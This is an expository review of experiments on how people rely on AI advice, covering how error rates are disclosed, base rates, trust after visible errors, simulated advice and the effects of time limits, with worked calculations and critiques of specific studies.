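The students in Holbrook and colleagues' study, for example, were right about 72% of the time before the robot spoke, so a student who expected the robot to do better had good reason to switch. But students may also have deferred without thinking about the robot's reliability, which would produce the same switching rate.

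People who are told nothing about errors make their own assumptions, so withholding the error rate is not a neutral condition. In *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by Brookings, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe an early-2020s online survey of about 4,000 people. Each respondent imagined one decision about themselves: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, gave some facts about each, and let respondents switch to the other.

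When respondents knew nothing about the accuracy of the human or the algorithm, 65% chose the human. When they knew that the algorithm had a high error rate but not how accurate the human was, about a quarter still chose the algorithm if it cost the same, and 42% chose it if it offered a better price. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate option.

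The survey described accuracy in words such as "fairly inaccurate", so respondents had to decide what a high error rate meant. Even so, the first result suggests that many people assume a human will make fewer mistakes when they have no other information. Holbrook and colleagues' online participants, however, rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. An experiment that withholds the error rate partly measures such assumptions, which vary with the task and with how the researchers describe the algorithm.

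The survey can't show how people use advice, because it asked respondents to choose who would judge them in hypothetical cases, where a bad choice had no consequences.

### The claim that most experiments are underspecified

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out, in principle, what the best decision was.

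They take their standard from statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A well-defined decision problem needs:

- an uncertain fact, such as whether a flight will be delayed
- a set of permitted actions, such as booking or not booking
- a description of how the evidence on the screen relates to the fact, including how common delays are
- a scoring rule that gives the reward or penalty for each action and outcome.

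Researchers should compare participants with an ideally rational person, who estimates the chance of a delay from how common delays are, updates that estimate with the evidence on the screen, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Even this person will sometimes be wrong. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes it sensible has decided well even if it stays dry.

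A flight-booking example shows why the scoring rule matters. A participant who books a flight gains $0.50 if it is punctual and loses $1 if it is delayed. A participant who doesn't book loses $0.50 if the flight is punctual and gains $0.80 if it is delayed. The expected scores are equal when the chance of delay is about 36%. A participant should therefore turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay, even though it will probably leave on time. Researchers who only counted correct predictions would mark this choice as a mistake 60% of the time.

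A well-defined problem also lets researchers investigate why participants lose points. Participants might start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from what they read, or choose badly given what they believe. If the researchers didn't tell participants how common delays were, they can't separate the first error from the others.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies from Lai and colleagues' survey, published between 2018 and 2021, to see how often experiments meet the standard. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

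| Information that participants received | Studies |
|---|---|
| Enough to identify the best decision in every condition | 7 |
| Enough in some conditions only | 3 |
| Not enough | 25 |
| Unclear from the published account | 4 |

Even if all four unclear studies met the standard, 28 of the 39 studies (72%) fell short of it in at least one condition. Only 7 of the 39 used the same scoring rule to analyse answers as to reward participants. The studies are several years old, and practice may have changed since.

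Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show that advice raised or lowered accuracy, even if participants knew nothing about the error rate. But they argue that such an experiment can't show that participants used the advice badly. Researchers can report that people followed 60% of the wrong advice, but they need further evidence to call this a bias.

Hullman and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that nobody is perfectly rational. They reply that they use the rational decision-maker as a benchmark for measuring performance and don't expect people to match it. Another is that participants can use their own knowledge, such as which flights tend to be late. They reply that the experiment then partly tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They propose recording each person's own prediction first and treating the decision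 as a choice between that prediction and the algorithm's.

Some tasks don't fit the framework. When Jessica Hullman set out an earlier version of the argument in a January 2024 blog post, a reader who had studied patients who were getting worse replied that doctors' possible actions ranged from hanging a bag of fluids to calling a resuscitation team. The reader added that one could rarely tell what would have happened under a different choice. Researchers who apply the standard strictly may end up studying only decisions that are easy to define.

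### Why the base rate matters

Participants who are told a model's error rate may still not know enough to decide when to follow its advice. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which 500 people each make 20 decisions about whether to book a flight. The researchers tell participants that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are delayed. They find that people who see explanations follow more wrong advice, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that the participants lacked the information to work out when to follow the model.

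Two invented sets of 1,000 flights illustrate the objection. In both, the model misses 100 delays and predicts 100 that don't happen, so it is right 80% of the time.

| | Half of flights delayed | One in five delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flights | 500 | 200 |
| Flights that the model predicts will be delayed | 500 | 200 |
| Predicted delays that are right | 400 (80%) | 100 (50%) |
| Predictions of punctual flights that are right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 700 of 800 (88%) |

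A participant who is told only "80% accurate" can't tell which column applies. A predicted delay is strong evidence in the first column but no better than a coin toss in the second, where ignoring it is not unreasonable.

Researchers often make the two answers about equally common to get enough examples of each. In the Australian experiment, half of the clips showed a weapon. Real threats and diseases are usually much rarer. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of threats and goes off for 10% of harmless cases. If half the cases are threats, 90% of its alarms are right, but if only one case in a hundred is a threat, about 8% of its alarms are right.

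A balanced experiment can therefore make it look wise to accept alarms that people at work would be right to doubt. It also gives participants far more practice at finding the target than people get at work, where they might see one real threat in a month. The calculations show that the best response changes with the base rate, but they don't show how people's behaviour would change. To test that, researchers would need to vary the base rate and tell only some participants what it was.

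### Stated and observed accuracy

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no experiment had conclusively shown whether information about a model's performance was useful, or to whom.

There is some evidence that people pay attention to a model's error rate. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomized experiments with laypeople for *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They varied both a model's stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy that participants observed in use. They recorded how often participants revised their predictions to match the model's, and how much participants said they trusted it.

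Stated and observed accuracy both affected participants' trust, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on what they observed. A sensible person would treat a manufacturer's claim in roughly the same way, relying on it at first and then giving more weight to experience.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied the effect of a model's confidence in each prediction as well as its stated and observed accuracy. Confidence strongly affected how accurate people believed the model to be. But stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed the model, especially after they had seen it perform.

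The model's stated accuracy had small effects on behaviour. In one of Rechkemmer and Yin's analyses, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer, and for 3.5% of the variation in the trust they reported. People may say that they trust a more accurate model more but use it in much the same way as a less accurate one.

Part of the difficulty could be that people don't know what a percentage means for their decisions. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tried explaining the figure with familiar analogies. The analogies could make the stated accuracy easier to understand, but understanding it better did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

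One possible reason is that the rule for following advice requires people to know h, their own accuracy, as well as r, and few experiments tell participants how well they would do alone. Reliability is also an average, so someone who learns that an algorithm has a reliability of 0.8 can decide whether to follow it in general, but still has to examine individual cases to find the fifth of its advice that is wrong.

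### Learning the error rate from experience

Professional operators don't necessarily notice a large difference in reliability. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) tested 22 US Army drone operators in the army's own flight simulator. During a 60-minute mission, a simulated aid sent reports of the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, each of which the operators had to check. For 11 operators, the aid was 90% accurate and 10% of its alerts were false. For the other 11, it was 70% accurate and 30% of its alerts were false.

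The procedure, as described, does not include telling the operators the error rate, so they apparently had to learn it by checking the alerts. Afterwards, the two groups gave similar answers on two standard trust questionnaires. (For one questionnaire, the report gives a test statistic of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.77, which are incompatible. A test statistic of 0.30 would fit.) The researchers had expected a large effect, a difference of one standard deviation between the group averages, but found less than a fifth of that.

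Answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the more accurate aid were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The researchers also report that accuracy affected trust most among tired operators, but that analysis divides 22 people into six groups. They recorded how operators used the aid but report results only on trust, so the results don't show whether operators relied on the two aids differently.

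The result was surprising because earlier work, including experiments with combat-identification aids by Wang and colleagues in 2009, had linked greater reliability to greater trust and use. An hour may have been too short for operators to notice the difference in reliability. If a mission produced ten alerts, the better aid would give one false alert on average and the worse aid three, but about 15% of the time the worse aid would give one false alert or none by chance. Each operator also saw only one aid and had nothing to compare it with.

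### Trust after a visible error

Other experiments have found that people react too strongly to mistakes. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reviews this earlier work. In the best-known case, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that forecasters gave too much weight to the errors of an algorithm that outperformed people, and often chose a less accurate human instead. Many later experiments found the same pattern, and some recent ones suggest that people react more strongly to errors that come early.

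A strong reaction to an early error can be reasonable if people don't know the error rate. A simple way to update an estimate of reliability is:

new estimate = (first estimate × its weight + right answers seen) ÷ (weight + answers seen)

The weight of a person's first estimate is the number of past cases it counts for. Suppose two people expect an algorithm to be right 90% of the time, and its first piece of advice is wrong. The first person had only a vague impression, worth two cases, so their estimate falls to 60%. The second had seen a trustworthy test report, worth 100 cases, so their estimate falls only to 89%. If both are right 70% of the time on their own, the first should stop following the algorithm and the second should continue.

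By this reasoning, withholding the error rate makes trust more fragile, and stating it credibly should make people more tolerant of a first mistake. If the algorithm's reliability is constant, ten pieces of advice with one error should lead to the same final estimate of that reliability whether the error came first or last. People who trust the algorithm less at the end because its error came first are overreacting to it.

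The kind of error also affects trust. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2007 review suggesting that people lose trust when automation fails on a target they find easy. This may be why trainees in the Australian experiment said they distrusted the labels after spotting one mistake. A wrong label on an obvious phone suggests a basic fault in the system and is harder to excuse than an error on a blurred image.

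Erlei and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads from one task to another. In their online experiment, 611 people played a farmer who predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, using three numbers for each crop. Participants received a simple rule for one crop but had to work out their own for the other, which was much harder. They could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI system. The system made either the best possible predictions for both crops or systematic errors for one of them.

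When the system made errors on the hard crop, people delegated fewer of the easy predictions, although its performance on the easy crop was unchanged. When it made errors on the easy crop, people could become more willing to delegate the hard one. Someone who doesn't know how the system works might reasonably take errors on one crop as a warning about the other, but that would explain only the first result.

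Erlei and colleagues also found moderate evidence that people were more willing to delegate the hard predictions when inaccuracies were small and constant than when errors were rare and large. A single error rate would hide the difference between these error patterns because it counts small and large errors equally.

### Simulated algorithms and false error rates

Researchers who want to vary the error rate often write the advice themselves. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), a draft essay, describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose which ingredients to replace to make meals lower in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues explained that they did not train a real model because they wanted to control how often the AI erred and in what way.

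A real model may make too few of the errors researchers want to study, and making it worse to produce more of them would also change other things about it.

However, scripted errors may fall on different cases than a real model's errors would. If a real model tends to fail on the cases that people also find hard, these shared errors make w larger. When a model that is better than the person disagrees with them, its advice is then more likely to be right than it would be if their errors were independent. Participants who learned from randomly placed errors would therefore have reason to trust such advice less than they should at work.

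Presenting scripted advice as the output of a working system is also a deception. Collins notes that this is common in human-computer interaction research, whereas experimental economics has a strong norm against telling participants anything untrue. Economists worry that people who suspect a trick will behave differently, and that people who discover one will be suspicious in later experiments. The second problem is greater online, where the same people take part in many studies. Withholding the error rate is less serious, because most experiments have to leave out some information.

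Collins suspects that many participants in the past decade did not believe they were dealing with a real AI, though he offers no measurements. Current language models can actually perform many of these tasks. But as he notes, they are hard to control, so researchers who use them lose some of the precision that made simulation attractive.

Some researchers also misstate the error rate. Collins discusses a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who wanted participants to rely too heavily on a model so that the team could test ways to correct that reliance. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training trials on which it had that accuracy. The model was 66.5% accurate on the test cases.

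If a participant is right 70% of the time, errors are independent and the answers are equally likely, advice that contradicts the participant's answer would be right 71% of the time with a model that is 85% accurate, but only 46% of the time at the model's actual accuracy. A participant who believed the researchers and reasoned correctly would have followed the model in these cases and scored worse than by keeping their own answers.

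Participants had little chance of detecting the difference. Collins points out that in 15 randomly chosen trials, a model with 85% accuracy would get about 13 right and one with 71% accuracy (the model's accuracy on its full training data) about 11. Someone who saw 12 right answers could not tell which model they had. He puts the plausible range for the true accuracy at roughly 70% to 90%, but the standard exact calculation gives a wider range, from 52% to 96%.

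Rastogi and colleagues defended the false figure as realistic, because a model often does worse on new cases than on the data used to develop it. This can indeed happen when an organisation introduces a model. Their experiment can show what people do when a trusted source misinforms them, and whether a change to the display limits the damage, but it can't show that people trust a model too much when they have accurate information about it.

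Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often created the same problem unintentionally. They reported a model's accuracy on its test data, then showed participants a selection of cases on which it did better or worse. If participants also received feedback, it contradicted the reported accuracy, which left no clear standard for judging how they relied on the model.

### Users of real systems may not know the error rate either

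One argument for withholding the error rate is that people who use algorithms at work often don't know it. A hospital may have only the manufacturer's figure, which comes from patients unlike its own. A lender who never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid can't calculate the rate. On this view, an experiment that discloses exact probabilities gives participants information that few users have.

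In her blog post, Jessica Hullman replies that leaving information out doesn't make an experiment realistic. People in an experiment have different goals and beliefs from people at work, and each participant guesses the missing information in their own way. Those guesses may not resemble the beliefs of doctors or loan officers.

Participants who use an unfamiliar algorithm for ten minutes in an experiment may trust it because a university provided it. A doctor may trust a system because the hospital approved it, or distrust it because a colleague had a bad experience with it. There is no reason to expect the two levels of trust to match. If participants switch to the algorithm's answer 60% of the time, that figure is a poor forecast of how often doctors would do so in a hospital.

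The criticism is less convincing for experiments that compare disclosure with silence. The difference between participants who learn the error rate and those who don't measures the effect of the information, whatever the uninformed group assumed. This effect is useful to know because so many real users are uninformed. Experiments without a stated rate or feedback also resemble a person's first days with a new tool.

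How researchers describe the result affects what an organisation does about it. Training is the obvious remedy if users follow wrong advice because they are biased, but it will not supply the error rate if they follow it because nobody has measured how often the system fails. He and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the error rate may not be enough either, since people also have to recognise which cases the system is likely to get wrong.

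## Experiments with a time limit

Recognising wrong advice takes time, because people have to examine the case for themselves. Passport officers, baggage screeners and emergency doctors often have little time. Researchers imitate this pressure by limiting how long participants can look at a case or take to answer.

A time limit can make people follow advice more often (more reliance), follow wrong advice more often (more over-reliance) or make more mistakes (lower accuracy). These effects are easy to confuse because each can occur without the others.

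### How a deadline adds weight to advice

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Evidence-accumulation models explain it by treating a decision as a running total of clues. Any clue can be wrong, but most point the right way, so the errors tend to cancel out as more clues are added. The person answers when the total favours one side strongly enough or when time runs out.

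In a simple version with two equally likely answers, a person who looks for t seconds is right with probability:

accuracy alone = Φ(k√t)

Here k describes how quickly useful evidence arrives, and Φ turns a point on a standard normal curve into a proportion (the inverse of the function z used for sensitivity).

Advice adds evidence all at once. If an algorithm is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, its advice favours an answer by odds of 4 to 1, and a rational person who knows this should reject it only when their own evidence for the other answer is stronger. With a = ln[r ÷ (1 − r)], where r is the algorithm's reliability, and d = 2k√t, such a person behaves as follows:

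share of right advice followed = Φ(a/d + d/2)

share of wrong advice followed = Φ(a/d − d/2)

For k = 0.4 and r = 0.8, this gives:

| Time to look | Right alone | Right with advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 66% | 81% | 98% | 91% |
| 4 seconds | 79% | 86% | 95% | 53% |
| 9 seconds | 88% | 92% | 96% | 27% |

After one second, the person rarely has enough evidence to outweigh the advice, so they follow nearly all of it. Over-reliance more than triples from the longest time limit to the shortest, even though the person uses the best possible rule at every limit. The advice also helps most at the shortest limit, where it raises accuracy by about 15 points.

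This part of time pressure requires only a case that takes time to examine and a moment when the examination stops, so a simple two-answer task can reproduce it. The deadline matters little if the answer is obvious at a glance or if looking longer reveals nothing new, as in Holbrook and colleagues' memory task.

The model assumes that people use the same rule with a time limit as without one. But they may panic or stop checking. To show this, an experiment would have to find that reliance on the algorithm increases by more than the lost evidence would explain.

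### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 US residents online on a task similar to a passport check. Each participant judged whether the two faces in each of 78 pairs belonged to the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for 2 seconds in one block of trials, 5 seconds in another and 10 seconds in a third. Participants then answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and answered again without another look at the faces. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of trials.

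| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Trials on which participants changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

(The first row follows from the published averages.)

Participants changed their answers significantly more often with 2 seconds than with 10, and this improved their accuracy. The advice raised accuracy by about 15 points at the tightest limit and 12 at the loosest. But participants would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time, so their main mistake at every limit was following it too little.

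The increase in changed answers overstates how much more willing people became to defer. Hua and colleagues counted changes as a share of all trials, not just those where the advice contradicted the first answer. People who see the faces for only 2 seconds make more mistakes, so advice that is usually right contradicts them more often, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. By a rough estimate from their figures, these extra disagreements account for about half of the increase.

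The confidence ratings fit the evidence-accumulation model. When participants had been guessing, they changed to the system's answer on 30% of trials with right advice and 33% with wrong advice. When they had been certain, they changed on 6.7% of trials, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Hua and colleagues had also expected people to accept more of the system's errors under the tightest limit, but found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy after seeing its verdict was 44% lower than before with a 2-second limit, 45% lower with 5 seconds and 31% lower with 10, but the differences between the limits could be due to chance.

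An earlier version of the experiment used an easier face test. It showed the same general pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant despite a large sample. The researchers suspect that participants did so well without help that the time limit could do little to lower their performance.

### Why few errors can hide over-reliance

Each participant in the face-matching experiment saw only two wrong verdicts at each time limit. The researchers kept errors rare because modern face recognition is accurate, but this made over-reliance hard to measure.

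Suppose a deadline raises the share of wrong advice that people accept from 30% to 40%. If each person gets wrong advice twice, someone who accepts 30% of it will reject it both times in 49% of cases, and someone who accepts 40% will do so in 36%. Many people in both groups will therefore look equally careful. Testing more people reduces this noise, but the result still depends on the few items where the advice was wrong, which were six pairs of faces in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

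Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem either. If 8% of the advice is wrong, accepting an extra tenth of that wrong advice lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, which people can easily offset by accepting more of the correct advice.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology workers, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a trained model. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

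Because the answers were numbers, the researchers could measure partial movement towards the advice. They used a variant of the weight on advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Mean reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

The advice may not have caused all of this increase. Pathologists who ignored the model would still have given slightly different estimates two weeks later, and the formula counts any such difference as reliance. If hurried estimates vary more, the countdown would raise the score even among those who ignored the model.

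Rosbach and colleagues measured over-reliance using the minimum share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing, which is 25%. They counted cases in which a pathologist's estimate was on the correct side of this threshold without advice but moved to the wrong side after the pathologist saw wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

In these 38 cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. However, they did not test the difference in error size for significance, and with 19 widely scattered errors in each condition, it could easily be due to chance.

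The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. The countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when pathologists worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the model's advice. This suggests that the advice offset some of the effect of the time limit, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

### Cadets and officers deciding on drone strikes

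Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They played drone operators and decided whether to attack after reading about the enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure at risk. They had 15 seconds in some blocks of trials and 4 in others, with and without a recommendation from an AI system. If they did not decide in time, the next trial began.

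Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong and in 60.3% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates.

The rate of attacks is a poor measure of reliance. If an AI system recommends attacking in half of the scenarios and holding fire in the other half, people can follow its advice much more often without attacking more often. The moral dilemmas also had no agreed right answer, so researchers could not use them to measure over-reliance.

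Participants did feel less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds. It also fell from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of the time limit as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. However, these ratings don't measure whether participants followed advice, and participants might have felt less responsible simply because they were rushed.

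The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* reports a more direct test, in which cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI support made participants more likely to make the wrong, morally questionable choices it recommended, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

Time pressure may affect moral decisions less than researchers had thought, according to the preprint. Another explanation, based on the evidence-accumulation model, is that people need little time to spot an obvious error, so a deadline removes little useful evidence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to use errors that take longer to find.

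### A limit of hours

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied a much longer task. They asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. From recordings of each developer's screen and keyboard, the researchers estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI:

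offloading score = (steps without AI − steps taken) ÷ steps without AI

The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, a statistically significant difference. Developers with less time also kept a larger share of AI-written code (15.2% compared with 5.2%), but this difference was not significant. Ratings of mental effort hardly differed between the two groups.

This is weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that it does and used the assumption to test their score. But the experiment shows forms of reliance that a two-answer task cannot record. A developer in a hurry can hand over more of the work, copy more of the output or ask fewer follow-up questions.

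### Earlier results on luggage screening

Several older experiments showed that time pressure can reduce accuracy without increasing reliance. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. In half the trials, a simulated aid that was 85% reliable gave its result before the image appeared.

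Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then used the mouse to uncover one small area at a time. This let the researchers record how much evidence people gathered, which can only be inferred in most experiments.

Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. Participants with less time searched faster but uncovered less of the image before deciding that it contained no weapon. A simple model of visual search predicts this. People can stop as soon as they find a weapon but have to search the whole image to rule one out, so a deadline mostly cuts short the searches of harmless bags.

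Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and participants became less inclined to report a weapon. The task's rules may have contributed to the second change, because participants knew that failing to answer in time counted as reporting no weapon.

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that participants depended more on the aid when they had less time. Participants had little reason to do so, because they were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues had found greater dependence under time pressure, but they used much tighter time limits and, in some cases, more reliable aids.

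Each participant in the luggage experiment also saw only two images in which the aid missed a weapon, the most dangerous kind of error, compared with 16 false alarms. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether people in a hurry will let a weapon through because the aid has cleared the bag.

A 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey shortened the limits to 4.5 and 9 seconds. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure harms decisions, noting that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of people relying less on a decision aid under time pressure. Both can be true, because people can accept many wrong recommendations and still follow the aid less than they would with more time.

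### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) found that time pressure clearly increased over-reliance, but only when participants saw the advice from the start. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted following either of the last two as over-reliance.

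In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The 60 seconds were only a recommendation, and after that the timer turned red and kept counting.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy score, advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
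| Accuracy score, advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown after a first answer | 79 | 55 |

The increase from 41% to 59% was statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues describe the increase from 36% to 44% as marginal. Having to answer first apparently made people examine the puzzle even when they were in a hurry.

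Relying on the advice may also have been a sensible way to save time. At these average speeds and scores, a person who saw the advice first would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes without a timer and about 22 with one. Someone who wants to treat as many patients as possible might accept a few more inferior medicines. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong treatment does compared with making patients wait.

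In an earlier experiment with 159 people, a time limit did not significantly increase over-reliance when the advice came first (51% without the limit and 56% with it). The participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and tended to keep working at the faster pace after the timer was removed. Experiments that test the same people with and without a limit can therefore underestimate its effect.

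### Time pressure and money

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared a time limit with a financial penalty. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people score little better than chance. Participants answered, saw a real model's advice and answered again. The researchers selected the model's predictions so that half were wrong.

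Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. Under the first, every right answer earned $0.50. The second also deducted $0.80 for every wrong answer. Under the third, a right answer earned the $0.50 only if the participant gave it within 30 seconds.

The time limit slightly lowered accuracy and made participants worse at rejecting wrong advice. Its effect on their use of correct advice was less consistent. Participants who received written explanations from a language model were significantly less likely under the time limit both to use correct advice and to reject wrong advice.

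Haduong and Smith attribute these results to greater reliance on the AI, but greater reliance would also have led people to accept more correct advice. Participants instead accepted less correct advice and more wrong advice, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. The evidence-accumulation model does not predict this, since a rational person with less evidence would accept more of both kinds of advice when it contradicts their own judgment.

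Under the time limit, participants had 30 seconds per review but took only about 20, so the deadline made them rush as well as limiting the evidence they could consider. The financial penalty made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### Where the experiments agree and differ

The table compares results under the tighter limit with those under the looser limit or none.

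| | Wrong advice | Reliance | Over-reliance | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 8% | Higher | No significant change | Similar |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors on about half of images | Higher | Equally frequent | Similar |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Some, obviously wrong | No significant change | No increase | Not given |
| Rieger and colleagues | 15% | No sign of a change | Not given | Lower |
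| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 40%, half of it merely inferior | Not given | Higher in one of two experiments | Similar |
| Haduong and Smith | 50% | Mixed | Higher | Slightly lower |

The most consistent result is that people do worse on their own when they have less time. Advice often makes up for part of the loss, as the model predicts, but not in the luggage experiment, where the aid was no better than the participants.

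The evidence on reliance is mixed. Reliance rose in the face-matching and pathology experiments, but the increases were small and partly reflect how the researchers measured it.

Over-reliance clearly increased only in experiments where at least 40% of the advice was wrong or inferior. More errors in the advice make an increase easier to detect, so the other experiments may have missed one. But the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues and by Haduong and Smith also used online participants and unfamiliar tasks, which could explain the difference instead. Over-reliance can also increase in other tasks. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions missed more of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25.

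The results also depend on which stage of the decision the researchers shorten. Hua and colleagues limited only the time for looking at the faces, so participants could take as long as they liked to consider the advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that limited the two stages separately. Less time to examine the case did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, while less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. People can save time by keeping an answer they have already given, or by copying the advice if they see it before answering.

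### What a timer imitates

A timer imitates one part of time pressure well, the need to decide before gathering all the useful evidence. The luggage experiment shows this, because participants with less time uncovered less of the harmless bags. A security officer who has 5 seconds instead of 10 to look at a real bag faces the same problem, even if the rest of the job is very different.

A time limit creates pressure only if it is shorter than the time people would normally take. Hua and colleagues note that people without a deadline usually match faces in 5 or 6 seconds, so their 10-second condition put little pressure on most participants. Some trainees in the Australian experiment felt no urgency in 20-second clips.

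Researchers also have to decide what happens when time runs out, and different rules give people different reasons to hurry. In the luggage experiment, a missing response counted as "no weapon". In the Belgian experiment, the trial ended without a decision, and in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments participants could carry on.

### Workload, queues and competing tasks

Time pressure at work often comes from having too many cases. Rosbach and colleagues, discussing the countdown in their own experiment, note that this is usually why pathologists are short of time. People with a large caseload can divide their time unevenly. A passport officer with an average of 60 seconds per traveller can spend 30 seconds on each of nine travellers and five and a half minutes on the tenth. A fixed limit of 60 seconds per case rules this out, so it may exaggerate how much time pressure harms decisions on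 difficult cases.

Careful checking also makes everyone else in a queue wait longer. If travellers arrive every 60 seconds and each check takes 65, the hundredth traveller waits more than eight minutes. The officer can see the queue growing and may feel pressure to accept the algorithm's result, whereas a participant in an experiment who takes too long loses at most a trial or a small bonus. Staff at a busy service desk face the same conflict between the person they are serving and the customers still waiting.

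Heavy workloads can also discourage people from looking for evidence. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may read the algorithm's ranking without opening the files. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who checked more of the information chose more suitable applicants.

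Kupfer and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people process information carefully when they have time and motivation, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as accepting a recommendation. Their participants checked more after a warning about possible system errors, but not after a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. When a photograph disappears after 2 seconds, participants have nothing left to check, so researchers can't observe whether they would choose to check or trust the recommendation.

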